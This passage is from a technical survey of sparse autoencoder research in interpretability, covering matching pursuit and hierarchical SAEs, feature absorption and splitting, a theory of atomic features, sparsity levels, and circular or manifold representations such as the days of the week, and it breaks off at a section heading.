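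A TopK encoder with k = 2 and the atoms as its weights would keep the two largest of the original dot products, 2 and 1.2, so it would turn on "greyhound", which is absent, and leave "dog" off. Subtracting the corgi's contribution before choosing again prevents this mistake. Training could find better TopK weights here, but only because these atoms don't outnumber the dimensions.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen. Write d for that atom, r for the residual before the step and r′ for the residual after it. Then

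d·r′ = d·r − (d·r)(d·d) = d·r − d·r = 0

because d has length 1. It follows from Pythagoras' theorem that each step lowers the squared error by (d·r)², so more steps never make the reconstruction worse.

The residual may not stay orthogonal to atoms chosen earlier. Adding "greyhound" with strength 1 to the example gives x = (1, 2.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit picks "corgi" with strength 2.6, then "dog" with 1, then "greyhound" with 0.64, which leaves the residual (0, −0.384, 0.288). This is orthogonal to "greyhound" but has a dot product of −0.384 with "corgi". The correct strengths were 2 for "corgi" and 1 for "greyhound", so matching pursuit overestimated the breed it chose first and underestimated the other. Matching pursuit therefore works well with overlapping atoms as long as only one of them is present.

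*From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this procedure promotes conditional orthogonality. The proof holds for any dictionary of unit-length atoms, whether or not they form a hierarchy, so it supports that claim less than it may appear to. Matching pursuit also picks the largest contribution first, which in the example was the breed, rather than working from general to specific. Whether training produces atoms arranged by level has to be tested experimentally.

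### A tree with known concepts

The researchers tested MP-SAE on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were top-level, and three of those had three children each. A child could be present only with its parent and never with a sibling, so each activation contained one or two concepts. Concept strengths varied around 1.5. Parents and children were orthogonal, and the researchers set the cosine between siblings to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

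- At 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered all the atoms and the codes. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs but not others, and gave siblings negative cosines that the data did not have.
- At 0.6, MP-SAE kept the levels separate and recovered part of the similarity between siblings.
- At 0.9, every design did badly. MP-SAE kept the levels apart but no longer matched the similarity between siblings.

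The negative cosines probably come from the nested loss. A parent atom that must reconstruct its children's activations alone does better if it shifts towards the children's average. Each child atom then has to subtract that average, which turns siblings away from one another.

The experiment favours MP-SAE in several ways. The data satisfy conditional orthogonality by construction, no two siblings occur together, and there is no superposition because there are only as many concepts as dimensions. When the cosine was 0, all 20 concepts were orthogonal, so the absorption in the older designs came from which concepts occurred together, not from overlapping directions.

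MP-SAE's success also depended on how many steps its encoder could take. The earlier absorbing dictionary, scaled to atoms of length 1, contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). On the activation (2, 1), matching pursuit picks the absorbing atom, then the general one, and gets stuck with a squared error of 0.25. The correct dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly in two steps, so training to reduce error favors it. But if the encoder could take only one step, the absorbing dictionary would have the lower error, 0.5 against 1. In the synthetic experiment, the encoder ran until it had reconstructed the activation almost completely. With a tight limit on steps, matching pursuit may encourage absorption as much as any other design does.

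### Vision and vision-language models

On real networks, *From Flat to Hierarchical* first compared how well the SAE designs reconstructed activations. The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, using 1.3 million photographs. Each SAE had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at every comparable sparsity level. Its error also kept falling when the researchers allowed more active latents than in training, whereas TopK's error could rise.

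MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the atoms it used together on one activation overlapped less. This fits a dictionary containing groups of similar atoms from which the encoder picks one at a time. It would also fit near-duplicate atoms learned from any other kind of data, because picking one atom leaves little for similar atoms to reconstruct. On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE tended to pick atoms resembling whole digits in its early steps and pen strokes later. This order runs from coarse to fine, although pen strokes are parts of digits rather than kinds of digits.

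The most interesting result concerns models that place images and captions in one shared space. Standard SAEs trained on such a space tend to learn separate latents for images and for text. The researchers trained SAEs on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five active latents per input, and gave each latent a modality score:

average value on images / (average value on images + average value on captions)

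A latent that averages 0.3 on images and 0.1 on captions has a score of 0.75. Most scores were close to 0 or 1 for standard SAEs, while many were near the middle for MP-SAE. The same pattern appeared in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The researchers suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text, which leaves shared content for later steps.

A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that a latent stands for a shared concept, because a latent that responds to zebras in images and to football in captions would score the same as one that responds to zebras in both. A better test would compare the latents that activate for an image with those that activate for its caption.

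### Language models reverse the ranking

MP-SAE did better than Matryoshka SAEs on the synthetic tree, but worse on most measures when trained on a language model. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained both designs and TopK on GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents. MP-SAE had the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and automatic explanations fitted its latents less well. Matryoshka SAEs did well on these last three measures. MP-SAE had a fixed maximum number of steps in this experiment, which may have restored the incentive to absorb, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

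In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with known concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that matching pursuit can exploit noise from superposition to improve its reconstructions without learning the true atoms. The synthetic tree could not have revealed this because it had no superposition. These results support the caution in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which presents MP-SAE as a tool for testing an assumption, not as a better general-purpose SAE.

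### Dictionaries with a built-in tree

Matryoshka and MP-SAE leave researchers to work out which latents belong together. Other designs build the hierarchy into the architecture, so that a specific latent can be on only if its parent is on. In the two-atom example, if "short" is a child of "starts with S", this rule excludes the absorbing code (0, 1). But the rule doesn't prevent "short" from becoming a top-level latent and absorbing the "starts with S" direction that way.

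Muchane and colleagues attach a small SAE to every atom of an ordinary TopK SAE. When a top-level latent is on, its small SAE adds at most one of 16 or 64 sub-latents, within a space of 4 or 8 dimensions. This closely follows the "corgi" sum, with one vector for the category and another for the member. On Gemma 2 2B, the design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents and showed less absorption. The better reconstruction is unsurprising, since each active latent can add a second atom. The extra atoms add little computation, though, because the small SAEs run only when their parent latents are on.

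The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into three other languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE, so the general latents depended somewhat less on the language of the text. Some of the learned trees are not strict hierarchies. For example, one top-level latent for marriage had a sub-latent for divorce, which is related to marriage but isn't a kind of marriage.

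The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues can have more than two levels. The latents from the top level down to each level must together reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, and unused latents are moved during training to parents that need more children. Cao and colleagues also criticise the usual test for parents and children, which is that the parent is on whenever the child is. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" passed this test as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was also weakly on for those two political words. They therefore also require the parent's and child's atoms to be among the five that align best with the direction of the child's concept, which they find by training a linear classifier.

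By this stricter standard, Tree SAEs contained substantially more true parent-child pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or MP-SAE, and they roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. Some advantage is expected, because their training loss encourages the property that the second condition measures. Cao and colleagues report that the rigid structure leaves more latents unused than other designs do, and that some of the learned pairs still fail the condition.

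A tree assumes that every specific concept has only one parent. The word "short" starts with S, is an adjective, and describes size. A latent for "short" can be the child of only one of the three general latents for these properties, and the other two remain as open to absorption as in a flat dictionary.

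## A test of whether single-direction concepts exist

Splitting and absorption give a reason to doubt that a network has a fixed set of concepts for an SAE to find. If the latents change whenever the SAE gets bigger, they may depend more on the SAE than on the network. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a fixed set could still exist. They take the linear representation hypothesis as an axiom, prove what SAEs of different sizes should learn if it holds, and check these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors.

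### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The postulate is that every activation x equals Az. Here A is the network's own dictionary, which contains M "true" atoms of length 1, and z is a code with no negative entries and at most K nonzero ones. This is the SAE decoder's equation, but with a weaker condition in place of near-orthogonality. For some positive number γ,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries

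The condition ensures that an activation has only one code. If z and z′ both produced the same activation, A(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2K nonzero entries, the condition then forces it to be zero, so z and z′ are the same code. Atoms that overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1) always meet the condition. It fails for the earlier dictionary in which two different pairs of atoms added up to (1.4, 1.4).

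The uniqueness theorem concerns other dictionaries that meet the same kind of condition and also describe every activation exactly. It assumes that every combination of K true atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Under that assumption:

- No dictionary of any size can manage with fewer than K active atoms.
- A dictionary with fewer than M atoms must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.
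- A dictionary with M atoms, of which at most K are active, is the true dictionary in a different order.

For example, suppose the true atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with one present at a time, so K = 1. The first two atoms can describe everything, because the third is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. But describing the third this way takes two active atoms instead of one.

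The proof links each true atom to the atoms that the rival dictionary uses to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K atoms at once, there are enough links to give every true atom a different partner, so the rival dictionary cannot be smaller than the true one.

The assumption about combinations is demanding, because it requires even "Tuesday" and "Friday" to occur in the same activation. The theorem also does not show that true atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

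### What a dictionary that is too small should recover

Nobody knows how many true atoms a large model has, and the number may far exceed the size of any SAE. The main result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is about dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which true atom i is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The tail mass of a dictionary with m atoms is

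T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

This is the average number of active atoms per input that a dictionary of the m most common atoms would lack. Now take an SAE with m latents and at most K of them active, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers true atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. To recover an atom means to have a latent whose own atom points in almost the same direction and which is on for almost the same inputs.

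A dictionary made of the m most common atoms has an average squared error of at most K·T(m), so a well-trained SAE cannot do much worse. Misrepresenting a true atom adds error roughly in proportion to how often that atom occurs. The SAE must therefore accurately represent any atom that is much more common than all the tail atoms combined.

The guarantee covers few atoms. If prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², the tail mass is roughly proportional to 1/m and the condition becomes i² ≤ m/C. For a dictionary of 10,000 atoms, this covers the 100/√C most common true atoms, which is on the order of 100, or 1% of the dictionary. For a general exponent α above 1, the number of atoms covered grows as m to the power 1 − 1/α. With an exponent of 1.2, the guarantee would cover about 5 atoms instead of 100, and with an exponent of 1 or less there is no guarantee.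 Trained SAEs did much better in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight.

The recovery principle also assumes that no atom always accompanies another, which rules out hierarchies. A further theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, the SAE has one latent that is on for the parent and one for each child. The directions are less certain. If the parent has strength s and the child strength t, then for any λ ≥ 0

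s·(parent) + t·(child) = (s + λt)·(parent) + t·(child − λ·parent)

Both sides use two atoms, which are active on the same inputs, so the data determine when each latent should fire but not the exact direction of the child's atom.

### Three predictions

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share many latents, and that large enough SAEs will have latents for both parents and children. To test these predictions, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which produce one vector for a whole text. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors. The number of active latents, k, rose from 32 to 128 with the size of the SAE.

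For the first prediction, they paired the atoms of each SAE one-to-one with those of every larger SAE, accepting only pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. An atom persists if it finds a partner every time. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents persisted (73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron). When the researchers compared which texts switched the latents on, instead of comparing directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. For Gemini they also trained SAEs from a second seed, and others with k raised to 128:

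| Latents | Original k | Atoms shared with a second seed | Atoms that persist | Atoms that persist with k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

At 32,768 latents, nearly as many atoms persisted in both larger SAEs as reappeared in an SAE of the same size trained with a different seed. Much of the disagreement between sizes may therefore be the same disagreement found between seeds. In the larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle implies.

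For the second prediction, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. When the researchers fitted principal components to the same collections, most pairs shared none, and no pair shared more than 15%. Principal components are a rather easy baseline to beat. When two of them account for nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within their common plane, so they can fail to match even if the collections are very similar. One of the five collections also contained the other four, so some pairs overlapped.

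The third test used labelled hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the ranks of biological classification. For each category, the researchers chose the best single latent on half of the data and measured its F1 score on the other half. The average score peaked at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. A larger SAE offers more latents to choose from, so some improvement was likely under any theory, but scores for parent categories should have fallen if enlarging an SAE only splits parents into their children. The geographical result is weaker than the other two. No SAE could reliably detect a city's continent until the researchers embedded a question about it, and they used a different question for countries, so they did not find parent and child in the same vector.

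They also searched the largest Gemini SAE for pairs of latents in which the broader one was on at least 70% of the time that the narrower one was. They found 114,762 pairs, some of which formed chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

### Why a broad latent can vanish and come back

If broad latents split in medium-sized SAEs but large SAEs have both parents and children, then some parents should disappear and return as the SAE grows. The latent for words that start with "a" did this in the Gemini SAEs. In the SAE with 512 latents, it was on for 96% of words beginning with "ab". The figure fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and rose back to 95% with 131,072.

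Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", their term for learned atoms that combine several true ones. For example, three orthogonal true atoms might represent "pet", "cat" and "dog", where half of the inputs are "pet" plus "cat" and half are "pet" plus "dog", all with strength 1.

- If the SAE can spare one latent for the family, its best atom points along 2·pet + cat + dog. The latent is on for every pet, but the squared error is 0.5.
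- With two latents, the best atoms are pet + cat and pet + dog. The error is zero, and no latent covers all pets.
- With three latents, the SAE can have one for each true atom. The error is again zero.

In this example, however, the third latent has no benefit, because two latents already reconstruct every input perfectly with only one active at a time. The separate atoms help only if the strengths vary. An input with "pet" at strength 1 and "cat" at strength 2 leaves an error of 0.5 with the combined atom, but none with two separate atoms. Even then, the SAE must be able to activate a second latent for that input.

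In the original series, k, the number of active latents, rose with the size of the SAE. When the researchers gave the small SAEs the same k as the largest ones, the parents no longer disappeared temporarily. They conclude that the main cause of splitting may be too tight a limit on active latents, rather than too few latents overall.

### The sparsity level as an assumption

Designers usually treat the sparsity level as a free choice and compare SAEs over a range of values. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that it has a correct value. If activations contain 11 concepts on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents rests on a false assumption, even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

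They showed this first with five orthogonal concepts, each present 40% of the time, so an average of 2 were present at once. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. They initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the atoms for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their atoms picked up a negative amount of its direction. By the same logic, a latent for French poetry could pick up a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction if the two rarely occur together.

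A two-dimensional example shows why mixing reduces error. Suppose half of the activations are (1, 0) and half are (1, 1), and only one latent can be on. The correct atom (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 0.5. The tilted atom (0.8, 0.6) leaves an error of 0.36 on the first kind of activation and 0.04 on the second, for an average of 0.2.

In a larger simulation with 50 concepts and a true level of 11, an SAE with 5 active latents reached an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when the level is too low, so training will not settle on it from any starting point. Too high a level also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas too low a level affected all of them. Lowering the level to 11 during training led to the correct atoms,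 but raising it to 11 from a low start did not fully undo the mixing.

For real models, where nobody knows the true level, they propose measuring the average overlap between atoms, because mixing makes atoms more alike. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once the level fell below about 200 active latents. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled concepts also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have levels below 100. The overlap measure assumes that a network's own concepts are close to orthogonal, which may be wrong for related concepts such as dog breeds, so the classifier results are more independent evidence. There may not be a single correct level, because with about 750 active latents on Gemma, some atoms seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

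This agrees with what happened to the letter "a", but the embedding results don't all favour a higher level. Raising k to 128 lowered persistence for all three Gemini SAEs in the table. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising k with dictionary size. That is plausible, since a small dictionary contains fewer of the atoms present in any one text. But their theorem uses the same K for every size, so designers can't use it to choose k.

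### The case against canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on language models and reached nearly the opposite view in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction error falls, the latent adds something it lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something it already had. Many latents were new. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest atoms in an SAE half that size had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. This shows that small SAEs are incomplete, but the recovery principle also predicts this.

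The evidence about atomicity is harder to reconcile with the theory. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of a large SAE. It rebuilt each atom from about four units on average. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check that these breakdowns were meaningful, they gave a language model the descriptions of an atom's parts and asked which of five latents the atom belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

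There are two ways to defend the atomic theory. First, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, and the remainder could include a direction specific to Einstein. Second, the SAEs may have had too few active latents. All eight GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44, although the largest had 128 times as many latents in total as the smallest. On the molecular account, a large dictionary with a tight limit on active latents should learn combinations of simpler concepts. Nobody has established the right number of active latents for GPT-2, but if this second defence is correct, the atoms should become harder to break down when the meta-SAE experiment is repeated on SAEs with more active latents.

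An example from Leask and colleagues shows where the two sides differ. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe every object with two active at a time, while nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" can do it with only one active. Under the uniqueness theorem, no dictionary can use fewer active latents than the true one, but the theorem doesn't apply here because each object has exactly one colour and one shape, always in the same proportion. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, a single "blue square" latent could not reproduce every mixture. Whether a canonical dictionary exists therefore depends partly on how freely the strengths of concepts vary in real networks, which neither group measured.

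Other critics dispute a broader claim, the strong feature hypothesis. This is the view that a network computes entirely with directions, each representing something people can understand, so that a long enough list of them would explain the whole network. They argue that there may be no single natural way to divide the world into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and researchers could keep adding latents to an SAE until it had one for every training example. Some knowledge may also have no direction of its own. A chess program that searches many moves ahead chooses a move based on how thousands of positions turn out, and it doesn't have to represent why that move is better. Even where a direction exists, it might represent something like a loop counter, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

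The atomic theory addresses the worry about natural divisions. It defines atoms by how concisely they describe the activations, without reference to human categories, and predicts that SAEs will converge on them. It does not address the other two objections, because the postulate is only about what makes up a vector at one layer. The postulate could be true even if later layers did not use most of the atoms or people could not interpret them.

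### What else could make latents persist

How far the embedding results support the theory depends on what SAEs would do if it were false. One possibility is that every latent would keep splitting as the dictionary grows. K-means clustering behaves this way. When Peng and colleagues ran it on the same vectors, the clusters got steadily smaller. The larger SAEs instead kept about as many broad latents as the small ones and added narrower ones, which is good evidence against constant splitting.

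A concept that fills a plane instead of a single direction could also produce matches. Four atoms spaced evenly around a circle are enough for any direction in the plane to have a cosine of at least 0.7 with one of them. A large SAE could therefore match a small one's atoms without either having found anything real. The researchers' stricter criterion counts a pair only if neither atom has any other partner above 0.7, which would exclude most matches on a densely covered circle. Under this criterion, 25% to 57% of the atoms still matched between SAEs trained on different data, almost the same as before.

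The possibility that common topics simply form clusters is harder to rule out. An atom that points towards the centre of a large cluster reduces the error whether or not the network has a special direction for that topic. Such atoms would probably persist across sizes and reappear wherever the topic was common, more reliably the more common it was. The first two tests therefore show that SAEs find stable, common structure in these vectors, but not that the structure consists of single directions that add together.

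The theory also sets no minimum for persistence, because the constant C is unknown. Simulations give a rough idea of what to expect when the postulate holds exactly. With 4,096 true atoms, 8 of them active, and a power law with exponent 1.6, between 94% and 96% of latents persisted on average at each size. Persistence here was measured by how similar latents are in when they are on, with a threshold of 0.8. On the embedding models, the figures for 4,096 latents were 60% and 66% by the same measure, even with a looser threshold of 0.7. The gap could come from noise, an imperfect k or a much longer tail of rare atoms. It could also mean that many concepts are not single directions.

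### From text embeddings to token activations

The tests used embeddings, whereas most SAE research studies the activations of individual tokens inside a language model. An embedding summarises a whole text, usually so that a search engine can find related texts. Later layers use a token's activation to predict the next token, and it may hold information about grammar and position that has little to do with the topic. Peng and colleagues suggest testing token activations as the natural next step.

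Existing results for token activations are less favourable. If concepts add up, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should add latents for the colour and leave those for the shovel on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives each, mainly on Gemma 3 270M, and looked only at the latents on the noun itself. Wide enough SAEs had behaved as expected in simulations, but in the language model, adding adjectives switched off latents that the noun alone had switched on. This comes closer to testing addition than persistence does, but it doesn't isolate the decoder's assumption. The encoder could miss a concept that is still present, a latent for a more specific concept could have absorbed it, or the model itself might represent a yellow shovel differently.

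Evidence about common latents also conflicts with the recovery principle, which implies that an SAE should get the most prevalent concepts right first. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of language-model SAEs and ranked latents by dominance, the average share of a code's total strength that a latent contributes. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them had near-duplicates. Dominance differs from prevalence, since a rare latent can be very strong, but the ten most frequent latents alone typically supplied about 8% of the total strength.

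Having too few active latents might also explain this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations, it did the most damage to the latents for common concepts. Zhang and Wang found that the top latents were more dominant in sparser SAEs in 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design they compared on GPT-2 Small. If this explanation is right, the dominant latents should become easier to interpret as the number of active latents rises. If they don't, the recovery principle probably does not carry over from embeddings to language models.

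## What happens when a concept is a curve or a surface

The recovery principle assumes that every concept has a single direction. The day of the week may need two directions, because some language models represent the seven days as points around a circle. An SAE can reconstruct such a circle accurately, but it has to use several latents because each of its atoms is a single direction. None of these latents represents the whole concept.

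### Days and months

Two unrelated concepts also span a plane, so finding a plane does not prove that a concept is two-dimensional. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a representation as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as with dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other. On a circle of radius 1, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8.

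To find such concepts, researchers grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, with the days, months or years in order. Days and months did the same in another language model, Mistral 7B. Automatic scores for irreducibility ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, but few other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and they don't know why.

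They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved an activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. These models therefore take the day from this plane. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly.

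A model can represent days or months on a circle without calculating by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. The circular representation of the answer appeared only several layers after the sum.

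### Curves and separate points

Seven points in a plane could be samples from a continuous curve or just seven points. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the days in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered the model from one day to another along the curve, its most likely answer passed through the intervening days in order, whereas steering in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to those the model produces without steering, at an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the straight line. They found similar results for months, letters and ages.

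*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the days of the week are nevertheless seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, where changes in the activation carry over almost directly to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed abruptly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found a similar shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an event's hour by less than two minutes,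 while an equally large change outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre instead of around the ring. In web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect each context had on all seven days.

These results are consistent with the plane but are evidence against the curve. They also weaken the claim that the concept is irreducible, because a line through two of seven exact points would contain two sevenths of the activations. If there are only seven states, an SAE with one latent per day describes them well, although it omits their order. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays take only seven values, so a concept such as colour may behave differently.

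A count with many possible values is a better test case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line so that it can predict line breaks. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. Replacing the part of an activation in those dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

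Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once. It had ten latents for this count. Each was active over a range of values, and for most counts two were active at once. Together the ten reconstructed the curve closely.

### Covering a circle by hand

A sparse code can be accurate without revealing the shape it describes. Suppose, for example, that the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, n atoms are spaced evenly around it, and only one latent can be active at a time. The atom nearest to an activation is at an angle φ of at most π/n from it. Scaling that atom by cos φ gives the best reconstruction and leaves a residual of length sin φ. The largest residual, halfway between two atoms, is therefore sin(π/n), which is 0.38 for 8 atoms and 0.10 for 32.

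If two latents can be on at once, three atoms 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, because each point is a nonnegative combination of its two neighbouring atoms. For example, the point (0.5, 0.866) is the sum of (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866). A one-step encoder can't compute all these codes, because the formula for each latent depends on which other latent is on. But it can compute exact codes for the four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), using ReLU latents that give the positive and negative parts of each coordinate.

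| Atoms | Latents on at once | Explained variance | Part of the circle covered by one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 95% | 45° |
| 32 | 1 | 99.7% | 11° |
| 3 | at most 2 | 100% | 240° |
| 4 | at most 2 | 100% | 180° |

The dictionary of 32 atoms explains almost all of the variance with only one active latent. But someone inspecting its latents would find 32 narrow detectors and couldn't tell from any single one that they form a circle.

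Training can favour this fragmented description. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1, the codes for 32 atoms have an average loss of about 0.103, compared with 0.127 for the exact codes for the four atoms. The loss of the exact codes is higher because their latent values add up to 1.27 on average.

### Sums of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to such cases. In their model, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

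x = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the original hypothesis. A manifold can span more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For example, one angle locates a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions.

An SAE captures a manifold that spans k dimensions if one fixed group of at most k atoms can reconstruct every point on it within a chosen error. The group must do this using the values that the SAE gives those latents. The recovery theorem states conditions under which capture is guaranteed:

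- Some k atoms in the dictionary span exactly the same space as the manifold.
- No two atoms in the dictionary overlap by 1/(2k − 1) or more.
- The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most δ.

A sparse search over the dictionary then captures the manifold with an error proportional to δ.

The theorem assumes that suitable atoms exist, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also uses orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised search, instead of a trained encoder. Its condition on overlap rules out tiling, in which each atom covers only part of the manifold. For a circle, the limit is ⅓, but neighbouring atoms in the dictionary of eight overlap by 0.71.

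A circle centred on the origin raises a further difficulty. The search needs only two atoms because it can use negative values. An ordinary SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three atoms in the plane. Among any three directions in a plane, some pair overlaps by at least 0.5, which is above the limit.

Capture is easier if the circle is off-centre. Engels and colleagues found that circles such as the one for days of the week are better described as cones, because activations also vary along a direction for intensity. Three atoms placed around a cone can reconstruct every point on it, with all three latents on. This satisfies the definition of capture, although the atoms may overlap too much for the theorem to guarantee capture.

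Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can tile a manifold that it doesn't capture. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and are rarely active together, as with the 32 atoms above. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so no small group of latents accounts for the whole shape.

Atoms that represent points instead of directions do not solve the problem. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such atoms share SpaDE's weakness with concepts that occur together, because each atom has to represent a whole combination of concepts.

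### Synthetic manifolds

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues built 128-dimensional activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents.

For each manifold, they chose a few atoms that best matched its true contribution, kept only the corresponding latents, and measured how much of the contribution's variance those latents explained. This score was highest near k = 4. The SAE shattered the manifolds when fewer latents were active and diluted them when many more were.

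Capture peaks at k = 4, which is lower than its definition would suggest. The manifolds span 2.6 dimensions on average, so the four present together span about ten. With four active latents, the SAE has only one for each manifold, which is too few to reconstruct most of them exactly, so capture at the peak must be partial. The patterns of which latents were active together separated the manifolds most clearly at k between 8 and 16, closer to what the dimensions imply.

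The experiment also provides little evidence about superposition. The 48 manifolds together span at most 126 dimensions, so they could all fit in the 128 available without sharing directions. Their random placement makes them overlap somewhat, but a language model may have to fit far more concepts into its activations.

### Manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

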